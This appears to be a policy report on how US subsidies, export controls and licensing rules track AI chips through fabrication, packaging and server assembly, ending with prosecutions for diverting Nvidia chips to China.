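The financial information is unusually good because of upside sharing. Companies have a reason to understate their profit forecasts, since a low forecast helps them argue for a larger subsidy. Upside sharing requires a company to pay the government part of a project's cash flow above an agreed threshold. Its main purpose was to get honest forecasts rather than to raise money. GAO found such terms in the contracts for 27 of the first 40 projects.

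Applicants disclose much less about their customers. They can name categories of customers instead of individual companies, and they describe their plans before the plant has sold anything. Even a complete list would contain the chip designers that order from a foundry, not the data centers that use the chips.

The main covenants in Intel's contract contain no condition on who may buy AI chips or what models may run on them. The contract required Intel to obey export-control law, so a serious export violation would also breach the award. Its one rule about customers was that if Intel sold its processor-design business, that business would have to keep buying at least 60% of its most advanced manufacturing from Intel's foundry. This rule was meant to keep American factories busy and did not restrict how anyone used the chips.

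The 85% test is the closest thing to a rule on end use, since it requires a company to document where people use the products containing its chips. But it covers only legacy chips from plants in countries of concern, so it doesn't help regulators find H100s.

Commerce could probably have asked for more, since Intel's contract cites a legal authority that lets the department make awards on terms it "considers appropriate." The department could easily have added a duty to report AI chip volumes by customer, including American buyers, to the financial reporting requirements.

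### The largest awards

The Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026) lists the awards and tracks the projects. The amounts below combine grants and loans. TSMC's figure includes up to $5 billion in loans and SK Hynix's up to $500 million.

| Company | Main use of the award | Maximum award | Status in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC | Fabrication in Arizona | $11.57 billion | Increased its own investment; reportedly moved the start of its second plant up from 2028 to 2027 |
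| Intel | Fabrication and packaging in four states | $7.87 billion | Paid in full; Ohio plant delayed from 2026 to 2030 |
| Micron | Memory fabrication | $6.44 billion | Award raised by $275 million; first New York plant delayed from 2028 to 2030 |
| Samsung | Fabrication in Texas | $4.75 billion | No announced change to its award or investment |
| SK Hynix | Packaging of high-bandwidth memory in Indiana | $0.96 billion | No announced change to its award or investment |
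| Amkor | Packaging in Arizona | $0.41 billion | Moved to another site; production delayed from 2027 to 2028 |

Most of this money supports fabrication. Amkor and SK Hynix together account for less than $1.4 billion of it, so the conditions give Commerce less leverage over packaging, the stage where AI chips are easiest to tell apart from other products.

An award also matters less to a company when it covers a smaller share of the investment. Samsung's covers 12.8% of the $37 billion it planned to spend in Texas. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told senators in June 2025 that 4% or less seemed more appropriate, and TSMC and Micron got below that level by promising to invest more. A lower share may be a better deal for taxpayers, but it also makes repayment hurt the companies less, relative to the size of their projects. TSMC's grant of about $6.6 billion, excluding the loans, equals roughly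 two weeks of its revenue.

### Intel's award becomes a shareholding

In August 2025 the government exchanged most of its contractual rights over Intel for shares. Under the agreement, the government would pay Intel about $8.87 billion (Intel, 2025). This consisted of the unpaid $5.695 billion of the original award, which Intel received early, and about $3.2 billion from Secure Enclave, a separate program to supply chips for defense and intelligence agencies.

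In return, the government got 433.3 million shares, a 9.9% stake, with some held in escrow until the Secure Enclave payments arrive. By mid-July 2026 the shares were worth $44.6 billion, about five times what the government had agreed to pay. But SiliconANGLE's *Trump says US government will take 10% stake in Intel* (2025) reported that the shares came without a board seat and the government had agreed to vote with Intel's board.

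Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing with the US securities regulator, lists what changed in the award contract. Commerce dropped the remaining milestones, the upside sharing, workforce requirements beyond those in ordinary law, and most other restrictions. These duties survived:

- the limits on expanding chipmaking in countries of concern;
- the limits on joint research and licensing;
- the ban on spending award money on plants outside the United States, dividends or share buybacks;
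- the restrictions on selling control of the company to prohibited buyers, including foreign entities of concern.

Commerce can still demand some or all of the award back if Intel breaches these duties. But GAO found that Commerce no longer requires progress reports on the abandoned milestones, and now counts all six Intel projects as complete because Intel has spent enough money. One of those projects is the Ohio plant, which Intel was still building in June 2026.

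Critics of the deal worried that government ownership would lead to favoritism. Commerce might also hesitate to punish a company it partly owns. The direct financial conflict is fairly small, because if Intel had to repay $7.865 billion, the government's 9.9% stake might lose only about $0.8 billion in value. The prospect of political embarrassment would probably deter Commerce more.

### The tax credit

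Companies can also claim a tax credit for investing in American chip plants, and for many the credit is worth more than an award. The CHIPS Act set it at 25% of eligible capital costs, and Congress raised it to 35% in 2025. At that rate, $10 billion of eligible spending reduces a company's tax by $3.5 billion. As of July 2026, only projects that begin construction before December 31, 2026 qualify.

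The credit has its own version of the expansion ban. If the company carries out a prohibited expansion in a country of concern, the government can take the credit back by adding it to a later tax bill, a process called recapture. The tax code applies this restriction for ten years after the subsidized property enters service. Orrick's *CHIPS Act* (2022), a law firm's guide, describes the limits as similar but not identical to those on awards.

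Recapture of the tax credit extends the expansion limits to companies that never got an award, and it increases the financial penalty for a breach by those that did. But a company claims the credit under general tax rules, without negotiating a contract, so the government gets none of the milestones or inspection rights that come with an award, even though it puts up more money.

### Enforcement so far

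No company appears to have repaid a manufacturing award for breaching a guardrail. As of July 2026, the Congressional Research Service had found no award that had been publicly rescinded or reduced. GAO found that, as of April, recipients had met every contractual due date, although nine unfinished milestones were behind their anticipated dates.

This record could mean the conditions are working, but the deadlines are also negotiable. Commerce amended its agreements with 14 companies between January 2025 and April 2026. For one of them, it moved all three kinds of deadline, including the clawback dates, and two projects will now finish two years later than planned. The company wanted to add another project that it could start operating sooner, so the change may have been sensible. But a clawback date has little force if the company can expect Commerce to move it.

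GAO also found that Commerce relied mainly on risk documents written before it made the awards to manage fraud risk, and lacked documented procedures for monitoring afterward, according to MeriTalk's *Watchdog Urges Stronger Fraud Controls for CHIPS Program*. Commerce's inspector general also audits and investigates the CHIPS programs.

Commerce has been much tougher with its separate research budget, canceling awards worth $7.8 billion. The largest was a $7.4 billion award to Natcast, a nonprofit running a national research center. Commerce declared the agreement void, saying the government had set up Natcast illegally, and took back most of the money it had paid. It also stopped paying a packaging-research company that was still completing milestones, and the company eventually stopped work. None of these actions involved a guardrail breach. They show that Commerce can cut off funds quickly,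 but also that a recipient can lose its money without breaking any rule. This gives companies less reason to accept new duties in exchange for future payments.

Commerce's hold over manufacturers will weaken as it pays them. By April 2026 it had paid out $13.1 billion of the $31.2 billion it had then awarded, with $7.9 billion of that going to Intel. The other recipients had received only about $5.2 billion of their $23.3 billion, or 22%, so for now Commerce can still withhold most of their money. Once it has paid, it would have to recover the money as a debt. The expansion ban will also expire ten years after each award, which for Intel is November 2034.

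Adding AI oversight to these contracts would now be difficult. Commerce has committed 89% of the money available for manufacturing awards, and it can't change an existing agreement without the company's consent. Commerce would have to offer something in return, as it did when it dropped Intel's milestones to get shares. New terms also wouldn't bind Nvidia or Google, which are not among the recipients.

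## Advanced packaging: classifying the finished chip

Export law gives the Commerce Department more influence over packaging than its subsidies do. A foundry can ship a die without knowing what finished chip it will be part of, but a packager handles the processor dies, the memory and the assembly plan together. In January 2025, BIS based its test for AI chips on information that a packager has.

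### On the packaging line

CoWoS stands for "chip on wafer on substrate," which is roughly the order of the work:

1. The packager starts with an interposer, a thin layer of silicon that carries fine wiring.
2. It sets the processor die and the HBM stacks side by side on the interposer and joins them to it through thousands of tiny solder bumps.
3. It mounts the assembly on a substrate, a larger base that carries power and signals to the rest of the server.
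4. It seals the package and tests it.

Each HBM stack consists of memory dies layered on top of each other and linked by vertical wires called through-silicon vias. They sit so close to the processor that an H100 can read about 3.35 terabytes a second from its five stacks. With slower memory, the processor would spend much of its time waiting for data.

The packager can see when a modest-looking die is being built into a powerful chip, the trick that worried the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025). If a customer orders dies with 25 billion transistors each and has two of them put into one package with HBM, the packager sees the combination.

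Transistor count and HBM don't reliably show whether a chip is for AI. Apple's M3 Max, a laptop processor, has 92 billion transistors, more than the H100, while Cerebras's wafer-sized AI processors contain no HBM. To classify a chip, a regulator needs its TPP, which comes from the designer's data sheet or from running the chip. Packagers run chips in the final test, but the designer normally supplies the test program.

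### HBM as a second count, and as a controlled item

Because AI chips use most of the world's HBM and only three firms make nearly all of it, a regulator could check a packager's figures against the memory makers'. Each H100 uses five HBM stacks. If the memory makers had delivered five million stacks for the H100 and the packager reported only 700,000 finished chips, 1.5 million stacks would be unaccounted for, enough for 300,000 more chips. Some of those stacks could be in stock or scrapped, and the regulator would need to know the chip design, because the H200 uses six stacks. But a company hiding chips would have to get both sets of records to agree.

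No government collects HBM figures for this purpose. The United States controls HBM to deny it to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) introduced the control in December 2024 under a new category, 3A090.c. Sellers need a license to send HBM to Macau or any country in Group D:5, though an exception covers some shipments.

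BIS first wrote the category to cover any memory stack that delivers more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimeter of footprint. An H100 stack delivers about 670 gigabytes per second from roughly 110 mm², or about 6 per square millimeter, three times the limit. The control applies to separate stacks. Once a packager joins the memory to a processor, BIS classifies the finished chip by its processing power.

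A month later BIS made it harder for China to produce its own HBM. It already restricted equipment and American help for Chinese plants making advanced DRAM, the type of memory in the stacks. But it had defined "advanced" with figures from an industry roadmap, and actual products of the generation it meant to cover had larger cells and lower density than those figures. So it raised the cell-area limit from 0.0019 to 0.0026 square micrometers and lowered the density limit from 0.288 to 0.20 gigabits per square millimeter. It also classified as advanced any DRAM die with more than 3,000 through-silicon vias, which a memory maker has little reason to include unless it plans to stack the dies.

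### A presumption against the chip

Before 2025, BIS told foundries to be suspicious of any chip that had more than 50 billion transistors and HBM. It then concluded that chips with fewer transistors could also meet the definition of category 3A090.a. That category has two alternative tests:

- a TPP of 4,800 or more; or
- a TPP of 1,600 or more and a performance density of 5.92 or more.

Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the processor dies in square millimeters. For the H100 it is 15,800 ÷ 814, or about 19, so the H100 meets both tests.

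The foundry due diligence rule of January 2025 puts the burden of proof on manufacturers. It applies to logic chips that are made at the 16/14-nanometer node or below, or that have non-planar transistors, which rise above the silicon surface. When a foundry or OSAT wants to export one of these chips or transfer it abroad, BIS presumes that the chip belongs in 3A090.a and is for data centers. The presumption doesn't apply to later sellers.

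The foundry or OSAT can overcome it in three ways:

- Designer route: an approved or authorized designer supplies a data sheet or other statement showing that the chip's TPP and performance density keep it out of 3A090.a.
- Foundry route: the foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the D:5 countries, and attests that the finished package is below the transistor limit.
- OSAT route: an approved OSAT packages the chip and attests to the same thing.

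A company that can't use any of them must treat the chip as an AI chip and get a license wherever an AI chip would need one, for example to deliver it to China or to a Chinese company's subsidiary elsewhere.

### Counting transistors

Nobody has to count the transistors individually. For each die, the company calculates

approximated transistor count = transistor density × die area,

where density is the number of transistors that the manufacturing process can fit into a square millimeter. It adds up the results for all the advanced logic dies in the package, leaving out memory and any logic made on older processes. Because the formula uses what the process can achieve, a designer can't lower the count by leaving part of the die empty.

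The H100 has 80 billion transistors on 814 mm², or about 98 million per square millimeter. At that density, a package would reach 30 billion transistors with about 305 mm² of advanced logic.

The limit is 30 billion transistors, but for packages without HBM it rises to 35 billion for shipments completed in 2027 and to 40 billion from 2029. The wording omits 2028, presumably by mistake. Three chips from designers that are neither approved nor authorized show how the test works.

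A chip with 25 billion transistors is below the limit in any year. If ASE, an approved OSAT, packages it and attests to the count, the foundry can ship it without treating it as an AI chip, even if it contains HBM.

A chip with 33 billion transistors and no HBM passes in 2027, when the limit rises to 35 billion. The same chip would fail if the foundry completed the shipment on December 31, 2026. With even one HBM stack, it would also fail in 2027 or any later year.

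A chip with 80 billion transistors and HBM can't avoid the 3A090.a category by transistor count. Its only option is the designer route, which requires performance below the 3A090.a limits. Nvidia is an approved designer, but the H100 stays in the category because the performance listed on its data sheet meets the category's criteria. Approved status still helps Nvidia through a license exception called Advanced Compute Manufacturing. Under this exception, AI chips from approved or authorized designers can move between private companies for development, production or storage without individual licenses, provided no recipient is in Macau or a D:5 country or has its headquarters or parent there.

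BIS considers it "very unlikely" that a chip below the transistor limits is an advanced AI chip, but that is less certain for the higher limits. Nvidia's L4, a small data-center chip without HBM, has about 35.8 billion transistors, a TPP of roughly 1,940 and a die of 294 mm². Its performance density is therefore 6.6, which puts it in 3A090.a. A similar chip ordered by an unlisted designer would fail the transistor test in 2027 but pass in 2029.

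### Who gets onto the lists

The Bureau of Industry and Security began with 33 approved designers and 24 approved OSATs. The designers include Nvidia, AMD, Apple, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet, as well as less obvious companies such as Boeing and the payments firm Block. Two of the designers, MediaTek and Realtek, are Taiwanese, and none is Korean.

The OSAT list is loosely named, since it includes TSMC, Samsung and Intel, which package chips they have made, and several firms that mainly test chips. Nine of the 24 companies are Taiwanese and six are Korean. JCET and Tongfu, the large Chinese packagers, are absent because no company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country can qualify for either list.

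BIS chose the first OSATs itself, using public and government information. Companies applying to either list must describe their ownership, their ties to governments and armed forces, and the advanced chips they expect to handle. They must also agree to let US officials review their sites. This gives BIS access to sites in Taiwan or South Korea that it would otherwise have no right to enter, but only if the company wants to be on a list. A committee of several US agencies decides whether to list a company and can later suspend or remove it.

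Authorized designers have a lighter, temporary status. They must be headquartered in Taiwan or in one of two groups of countries that cooperate with US export controls, and neither they nor their parent company can be located in Macau or a D:5 country. They must also provide information to their foundry, which passes it on to BIS.

Part of that information is a vetting form with 21 yes-or-no questions about the designer. Among other things, it asks whether:

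- the company lacks a website, or has an invalid address;
- its senior managers or technical leaders overlap with those of a company on a US restricted-party list;
- any company in its corporate hierarchy has its headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country;
- the order is too large for a company of its size;
- it is paying more than the market price, or someone in an unrelated country is paying for it.

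Any "yes" is a warning sign, and the foundry must resolve it before going ahead.

Every three months, the foundry sends BIS the form along with each authorized designer's name and contact details, the products the designer bought that fall under 3A090.a or that BIS presumes do, and the quantity of each. By the end of November 2026, seven of these reports had come due.

A quarterly count of AI chips by designer is close to what an overseer would want, but foundries don't have to report sales to approved designers, which include Nvidia, AMD, Alphabet and Amazon. BIS therefore gets figures for small and unfamiliar companies but not for the ones that design most of the world's AI chips. The exemption makes sense if the goal is to keep chips from restricted buyers, since Nvidia is unlikely to lie about what its own chips can do. BIS can require reports on an approved company only if it sees a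 national-security or foreign-policy concern.

### More time for designers, and the cost to industry

Authorized status was meant to be temporary, covering designers while they sought approval. From April 13, 2026, a designer would keep the status only if it had applied for the approved list, and for no more than 180 days after applying. Six days before that date, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) postponed the change to December 31, 2026, in *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026). BIS wanted to give companies more time to apply and itself more time to process the applications. It estimated that the extension would add 20 approved designers.

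A designer that applies on December 31, 2026, would stay authorized until June 29, 2027. But the rule, read literally, treats early applicants worse. A designer that applied before early July 2026 and is still waiting for a decision would use up its 180 days before the year ends, so it would lose its authorized status on the day the new condition takes effect. BIS may not intend to apply the wording that way.

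The transistor limits give companies the clearer guidance they had requested from BIS on how to tell whether a chip is controlled. The US Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Public Comment on January 16 IFR* (2025) responded to the rule and to related controls on chipmaking and advanced computing. BIS expected 375 more license applications a year and 1,704 other submissions. It estimated that the other submissions would take 385 hours in total, or less than 14 minutes each, which is enough time for a foundry to fill in a form but hardly enough to investigate a customer.

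### The November 2026 restrictions

Under the original rule, a Chinese designer couldn't become approved or authorized, but it could still use the foundry and OSAT routes. These depended on who packaged the chip and how many transistors it had, not on the designer's nationality. A phone chip with 19 billion transistors designed in Beijing could pass, and so could a small AI chip.

A small AI chip with a TPP just under 1,600 stays outside 3A090.a, but ten of them have about the same theoretical performance as an H100. The ten would usually achieve less in practice, because data moves more slowly between chips than within one. 이 describes the worry in Washington that Chinese investors were setting up front companies in Southeast Asia and splitting designs into chips that each fell below the limit, for Korean and Taiwanese foundries to make.

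The November 2026 rule closes the foundry and OSAT routes to two groups of designers:

- those located in Country Groups D:1, D:4 or D:5, which include China and Russia, or with an ultimate parent there;
- those in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil.

The Bureau of Industry and Security considers the risk of diversion higher than normal in the second group of countries, and now requires licenses for AI chips going there. Only the designer route remains, and a Chinese company can't qualify for it, so its foundry needs a license. A Singaporean company with no Chinese parent can still apply for approved status, but it can't use the temporary authorized status while it waits because Singapore is not in the required country groups.

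The changes affect the three example chips as follows, again assuming that the designer is neither approved nor authorized.

| Finished chip | Designer in Taiwan or South Korea, no parent in a restricted country | Designer in China or Singapore, since November 19, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 billion transistors | Passes on the packager's attestation | Presumed to be an AI chip |
| 33 billion, no HBM, shipped in 2027 | Passes on the packager's attestation | Presumed to be an AI chip |
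| 80 billion, with HBM | Presumed to be an AI chip | Presumed to be an AI chip |

TSMC immediately told staff to halt affected Chinese orders at 16 nanometers and below until the customer obtained a US license, according to sources in The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026). TSMC's guidance generally limits these customers to 28- and 40-nanometer processes, and only for chips without HBM or advanced packaging. BIS's presumption doesn't cover ordinary 28-nanometer chips, so TSMC appears more cautious here than the presumption requires. Another source said that some Chinese AI chip designers had been using TSMC's 7-nanometer process until the rule took effect, though Reuters, which wrote the story, couldn't verify how.

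Samsung also paused some shipments. *美 수출통제 강화에 삼성·TSMC, 중국행 첨단 칩 일부 출하 중단* (박, 2026) summarizes a Financial Times report that names two of Samsung's Chinese customers: Kunlun, the AI chip unit of the search company Baidu, and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Samsung has not stopped all deliveries to them, and the quantity affected is unknown.

Phone chips are affected too, because their makers can no longer avoid the license requirement by showing that a chip isn't for AI. An industry source quoted by the Financial Times expected Washington to approve most licenses for consumer phone chips, but thought the wait could seriously disrupt production. This is a drawback of the change, since the old transistor limit would have cleared many of those chips in a single step. Companies have until January 19, 2027 to send BIS comments. Morrison Foerster notes that the rule arrived amid predictions of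 intense congressional oversight of how the administration handles chip diversion, which probably makes a quick reversal less likely.

The consequences differ between Korean and Taiwanese firms. The six Korean OSATs keep their approved status, but their attestations no longer help customers in the excluded countries. Samsung's foundry competes for those customers and has far less other business to rely on than TSMC. Korean designers keep the foundry and OSAT routes for smaller chips. For larger chips, designers that are not yet approved must apply by the end of 2026 or lose the designer route. Taiwan's MediaTek and Realtek don't face that deadline because they were on the approved list from the start.

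### How far the system relies on attestations

BIS decided that a foundry can't rely solely on its customer's description of a chip. Each of the three routes still depends on a company's statement, but that company must be one BIS has vetted or a foundry that packaged the chip itself.

The packager's statement is fairly easy to check afterward. A laboratory can open a finished chip, measure the dies, identify the process and see whether HBM is present, much as TechInsights did when it found TSMC's die in Huawei's processor. TSMC's 7-nanometer process fits roughly 90 million transistors into a square millimeter. A 665 mm² die made with it would count as about 60 billion transistors, twice the 30 billion limit. TSMC could not truthfully have attested that such a die was below the limit, regardless of the customer named on the order.

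A designer's statement about TPP is harder to check. Customers would notice if the published performance of a chip on general sale were wrong, but a chip that a company designs only for its own data centers may have no outside customers. Intel and IBM are on both lists, so either could design a chip, package it and vouch for it with no other company involved.

Firms on the lists have a reason to be honest. An OSAT that BIS delists can no longer clear chips for unlisted designers and might lose those customers to a competitor. The threat is weaker against TSMC, because the foundry route doesn't depend on being on a list and the US government needs TSMC's output.

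The November rule also changes what companies must vouch for. A packager can measure a die but can't tell from the package who owns the company that designed it. TSMC now has to examine its customers' parent companies, major shareholders, packagers and shipping routes, including for orders placed through subsidiaries in Taiwan, the United States, Europe and Japan. It will depend on company registers and customers' answers, and a well-run front company can make both look convincing. BIS has closed a loophole in the transistor test by relying more on the kind of information that failed in the Sophgo case.

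BIS could use the packaging stage to oversee AI developers in general more than it does now. Packagers know how many AI chips they finish and for which designer, and the memory makers' sales could confirm it. But foundries report only on authorized designers, and the presumption applies only to exports and to transfers abroad. If a company packages Nvidia's chips in Arizona and delivers them to a data center in Texas, it doesn't have to give BIS an attestation or a report. BIS could get a nearly complete quarterly count of AI chips made outside China by extending the existing report to approved designers and to chips that never leave the United States. It would probably need new authority from Congress to cover the domestic chips, because its present powers concern exports.

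## Server assembly and shipment

Server makers often sell to the companies that will run the machines, whereas packagers usually work for chip designers. A server maker is therefore the first firm in the supply chain that can tell a regulator who is buying a particular batch of AI chips and what address they are going to. But there are far more server makers than foundries, and their machines may pass through resellers in several countries before anyone uses them.

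### From chips to racks

A competent electronics manufacturer can assemble servers almost anywhere. For the H100, the work goes roughly like this:

1. A contract manufacturer mounts eight chips on a baseboard, a large circuit board with switches that let the chips exchange data quickly.
2. The server maker fits the baseboard into a metal case with the server's other components, such as memory, storage and power supplies.
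3. It runs the machine under heavy load to find faulty parts.
4. It ships the server by itself, or bolts several into a rack and cables them together.

Nvidia now also sells designs in which the whole rack works as one system. Its GB200 NVL72 links 72 chips in a liquid-cooled cabinet that weighs more than a ton and draws about 120 kilowatts. A cluster of 20,000 H100s needs 2,500 servers, but 20,000 of the newer chips fit in about 280 racks. These racks should be easier to track than individual servers, because there are fewer of them and few buildings can power and cool them.

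A server maker gives each machine a serial number and records which boards and chips went into it, partly to handle warranty claims. Its sales records show who ordered the machine, who paid and where it went. A later repair request may show that the machine has moved. A regulator with access to these records could establish, for example, that 40 particular servers containing 320 identifiable chips went to a certain warehouse on a certain day. The records would not show whether the buyer kept the servers or what anyone computed on them.

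### More firms and more borders

BIS was able to list 24 approved packagers, but it has no such list for server makers. These include Taiwanese contract manufacturers such as Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron, and brands such as Dell, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, Lenovo and Super Micro. After the brands come distributors, resellers, brokers and freight companies, and a new reseller needs little more than a bank account and a supplier.

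A manufacturer's delivery records are probably close to accurate about who owns the servers when the buyer is one of the biggest owners, such as Amazon or Microsoft, which can order thousands directly and install them in its own buildings. The records are least reliable for small, unfamiliar buyers, who are also the most likely to resell the machines.

Two criminal cases show how records can fail to reveal where servers end up. In the first, according to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a manufacturer assembled servers in the United States, shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to a buyer in Southeast Asia. Prosecutors allege that the buyer then sent them to China. The manufacturer's records named the buyer as the end user.

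The second case began with a sale inside the United States. Hao Global, a small company in Texas, agreed to buy 300 baseboards from Lenovo for $55.6 million, The Wire China reports. The baseboards held 800 H100s and 1,600 H200s. KEDT (2025), a Texas public broadcaster, quoted the local US attorney describing Hao Global as a shell company with "virtually no assets or resources." Lenovo had a record of the buyer's name and the 2,400 chips, but it needed no export license for a domestic sale and did not have to tell BIS about the order.

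### The license as a questionnaire

Before goods that need an export license can ship, the applicant must identify the buyer, any intermediate recipients and the end user, and describe the goods and their quantity, value and intended use. Officials from several departments can review the application and refuse permission or attach conditions. The exporter must keep its records for five years, and lying on the application is a crime.

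If a destination requires no license, the exporter normally still files shipping data with the government but does not need approval for the sale. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes shipments from Los Angeles with paperwork that listed Malaysia or Singapore as the destination. The paperwork appeared valid when the shipments left because, according to prosecutors, exports to those countries did not require a license at the time.

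A license can also require the exporter to find out who will use the machines and to pass restrictions on to the buyer. The US policy on selling H200s to China is the most detailed example.

### Licensing H200s for China

Until January 2026, BIS presumed that it would deny any application to send chips in this class to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that with case-by-case review for some of them. To qualify, a chip must have:

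- a TPP below 21,000; and
- total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

The H200 qualifies comfortably, with the same TPP as the H100, about 15,800, and a memory bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second. AMD's MI325X barely qualifies, with a TPP of about 20,900. Nvidia's B200, at about 36,000, does not qualify. To qualify, a chip must also have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule.

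The exporter then has to supply a long list of certifications and evidence.

The exporter must certify that the order won't use foundry capacity needed for American customers and show that the export won't delay their orders. It must also tell BIS how many of the chips it has shipped to US customers for use in the United States. BIS's explanation of the rule caps shipments to China and Macau at half that number, while the binding text caps them at half the total TPP of those chips. For a single chip model, the two caps are the same. If Nvidia had shipped 600,000 H200s to American users by the date of its application, it could send up to 300,000 to China.

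An independent laboratory headquartered in the United States must test a sample from every shipment, and must do so on American soil. It checks the chip's total processing performance (TPP), memory bandwidth, memory capacity and how fast it exchanges data with other chips. The laboratory chooses the sample and must have no financial interest in the sale beyond its fee.

The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military or weapons use and obtain a description of how the Chinese recipient screens its customers. If the recipient intends to rent out computing power, BIS wants a list of remote users that are located in, or have an ultimate parent company in, Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela.

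A recipient that rents out the chips must not transfer the weights of models trained on them to anyone not disclosed in the application, unless BIS agrees. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model elsewhere.

The testing requirement fixes a weakness at the packaging stage, where BIS often has to trust a designer's own figures. It also brings the hardware within physical reach of American officials, because case-by-case review is available only for exports from the United States. A chip packaged in Taiwan must therefore be shipped to the United States before it can be exported to China under this policy.

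The rule is strictest about the chip's performance, which was probably the least doubtful part of the transaction. The user requirements are harder to verify. Nvidia can confirm what an H200 does, but it has to rely on a Chinese data center for the names of that center's customers, and the list covers only the users intended at the time of the application. BIS reserves the right to check the certifications by any method it considers appropriate, but it would find that difficult in China without the Chinese government's help.

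BIS can ask who will remotely use an H200 in Shanghai, how the operator screens customers and where the resulting models may go, but nobody has to answer those questions about the same chip in Texas.

BIS expected about 100 more license applications a year. US law generally keeps applications confidential, so outsiders learn of approvals mainly from companies and the press. Any licenses BIS has approved under the new policy have not restored Nvidia's position in China. This limits what BIS can learn from the licenses, because it gets no list of users for a Huawei server.

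### Chinese companies buying abroad

Under the January rule, Chinese companies can face stricter licensing for H200s at their overseas data centers than at those in China. A supplier can get case-by-case review to ship H200s to a Chinese company in Shanghai, but BIS still presumes that it will deny a license to ship them to the same company's subsidiary in Malaysia. Because Chinese companies would normally prefer to put their chips where American rules are looser, the rule could lead them to install H200s in China rather than abroad.

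For about a year, however, some companies seem to have doubted whether the overseas requirement, which BIS had introduced in 2023, applied. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which set up a worldwide licensing system for AI chips, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster notes that this left companies unsure which parts of the earlier rules and guidance were still valid.

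In guidance issued in May 2026, BIS said that a license was required for advanced chips going to a company with its headquarters or parent in China, wherever outside the United States the company operates (Tolomia, 2026, *The U.S. is closing a loophole that let Chinese firms buy Nvidia*). A BIS spokesperson described this as a clarification of existing rules. Nvidia said the guidance did not affect it because the Commerce Department had already informed it of the requirement by letter.

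In the guidance, BIS restated who could buy more chips but did not require data centers to stop using or servicing chips they already had. The chips that Chinese subsidiaries had acquired in the meantime therefore stayed in operation. One person in the chip supply chain told Reuters that these chips numbered in the hundreds of thousands.

A seller can follow the guidance only if it knows who owns its customer. Ownership is easy to establish for a well-known company's subsidiary, but a new Malaysian company with a local director and unnamed investors requires the same kind of investigation that TSMC does on chip designers. The seller also has many more customers to check than TSMC does.

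### Five countries that now need licenses

Since November 19, 2026, a Commerce Department rule has also required licenses to export advanced AI chips, and servers containing them, to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The department can add other countries to the Bureau of Industry and Security's list. The rule restored earlier license requirements for Country Groups D:1 and D:4, which include several states in Central Asia and the Middle East.

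The license requirement for the five countries depends on the destination, so a seller can no longer avoid it by failing to discover that a buyer has a Chinese parent company. A Singaporean bank ordering eight servers for itself needs a license, just as a front company does. This delays honest buyers, but it lets BIS question a buyer before the seller ships the servers.

Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from the license requirement if the exporter meets certain reporting requirements. Microsoft can therefore equip a data center in Malaysia without an individual license, but BIS should learn of the shipment. This is an unusual case of BIS collecting information about American companies' own AI hardware, and it does not cover hardware that stays in the United States.

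The exemption is based on the assumption that American companies are safe recipients, but a CBS News investigation cast doubt on this. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) recounts the investigation's finding that some US-based companies with Chinese owners had leased or sold advanced chips to other companies in Southeast Asia. A company whose ultimate parent is Chinese would still need a license under the older rule. The rules may be less clear about ownership by a private investor or through several small stakes, because they refer to parent companies.

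BIS also wants the five governments to help enforce its export controls. It has threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, new license requirements and a lower status in the US export-control system. These threats matter because a US license binds the exporter, but stopping a truck or searching a warehouse requires local customs officers.

### What the Justice Department has charged

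The largest case involves servers that went through Taiwan. An indictment made public in March 2026 charged three people linked to Super Micro, a Californian server maker: Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, an outside broker. The Department of Justice alleges that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers at their direction in 2024 and 2025, and that at least $510 million worth reached China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

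Prosecutors charged each defendant with three counts of conspiracy, for violating the Export Control Reform Act, smuggling, and defrauding the United States. The first count, under the law behind most of BIS's rules, carries up to 20 years in prison. Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Sun's sentencing is set for September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027, and Chang remains at large. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro, which says it has cut ties with all three.

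Super Micro's compliance staff had looked into the buyer. EconoTimes reports that they counted 2,107 servers in August 2025 and that the Commerce Department carried out an inspection in December. Prosecutors allege that the real servers were already in China both times.

Alan Hao Hsu, the owner of Hao Global, was caught sooner. The Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* says that he and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. KEDT dates his arrest to May 2025. Hsu and his company pleaded guilty that October, and he faced up to ten years in prison. The local US attorney called it the first conviction in an AI diversion case. In the wider investigation, authorities seized more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash and charged two other men.

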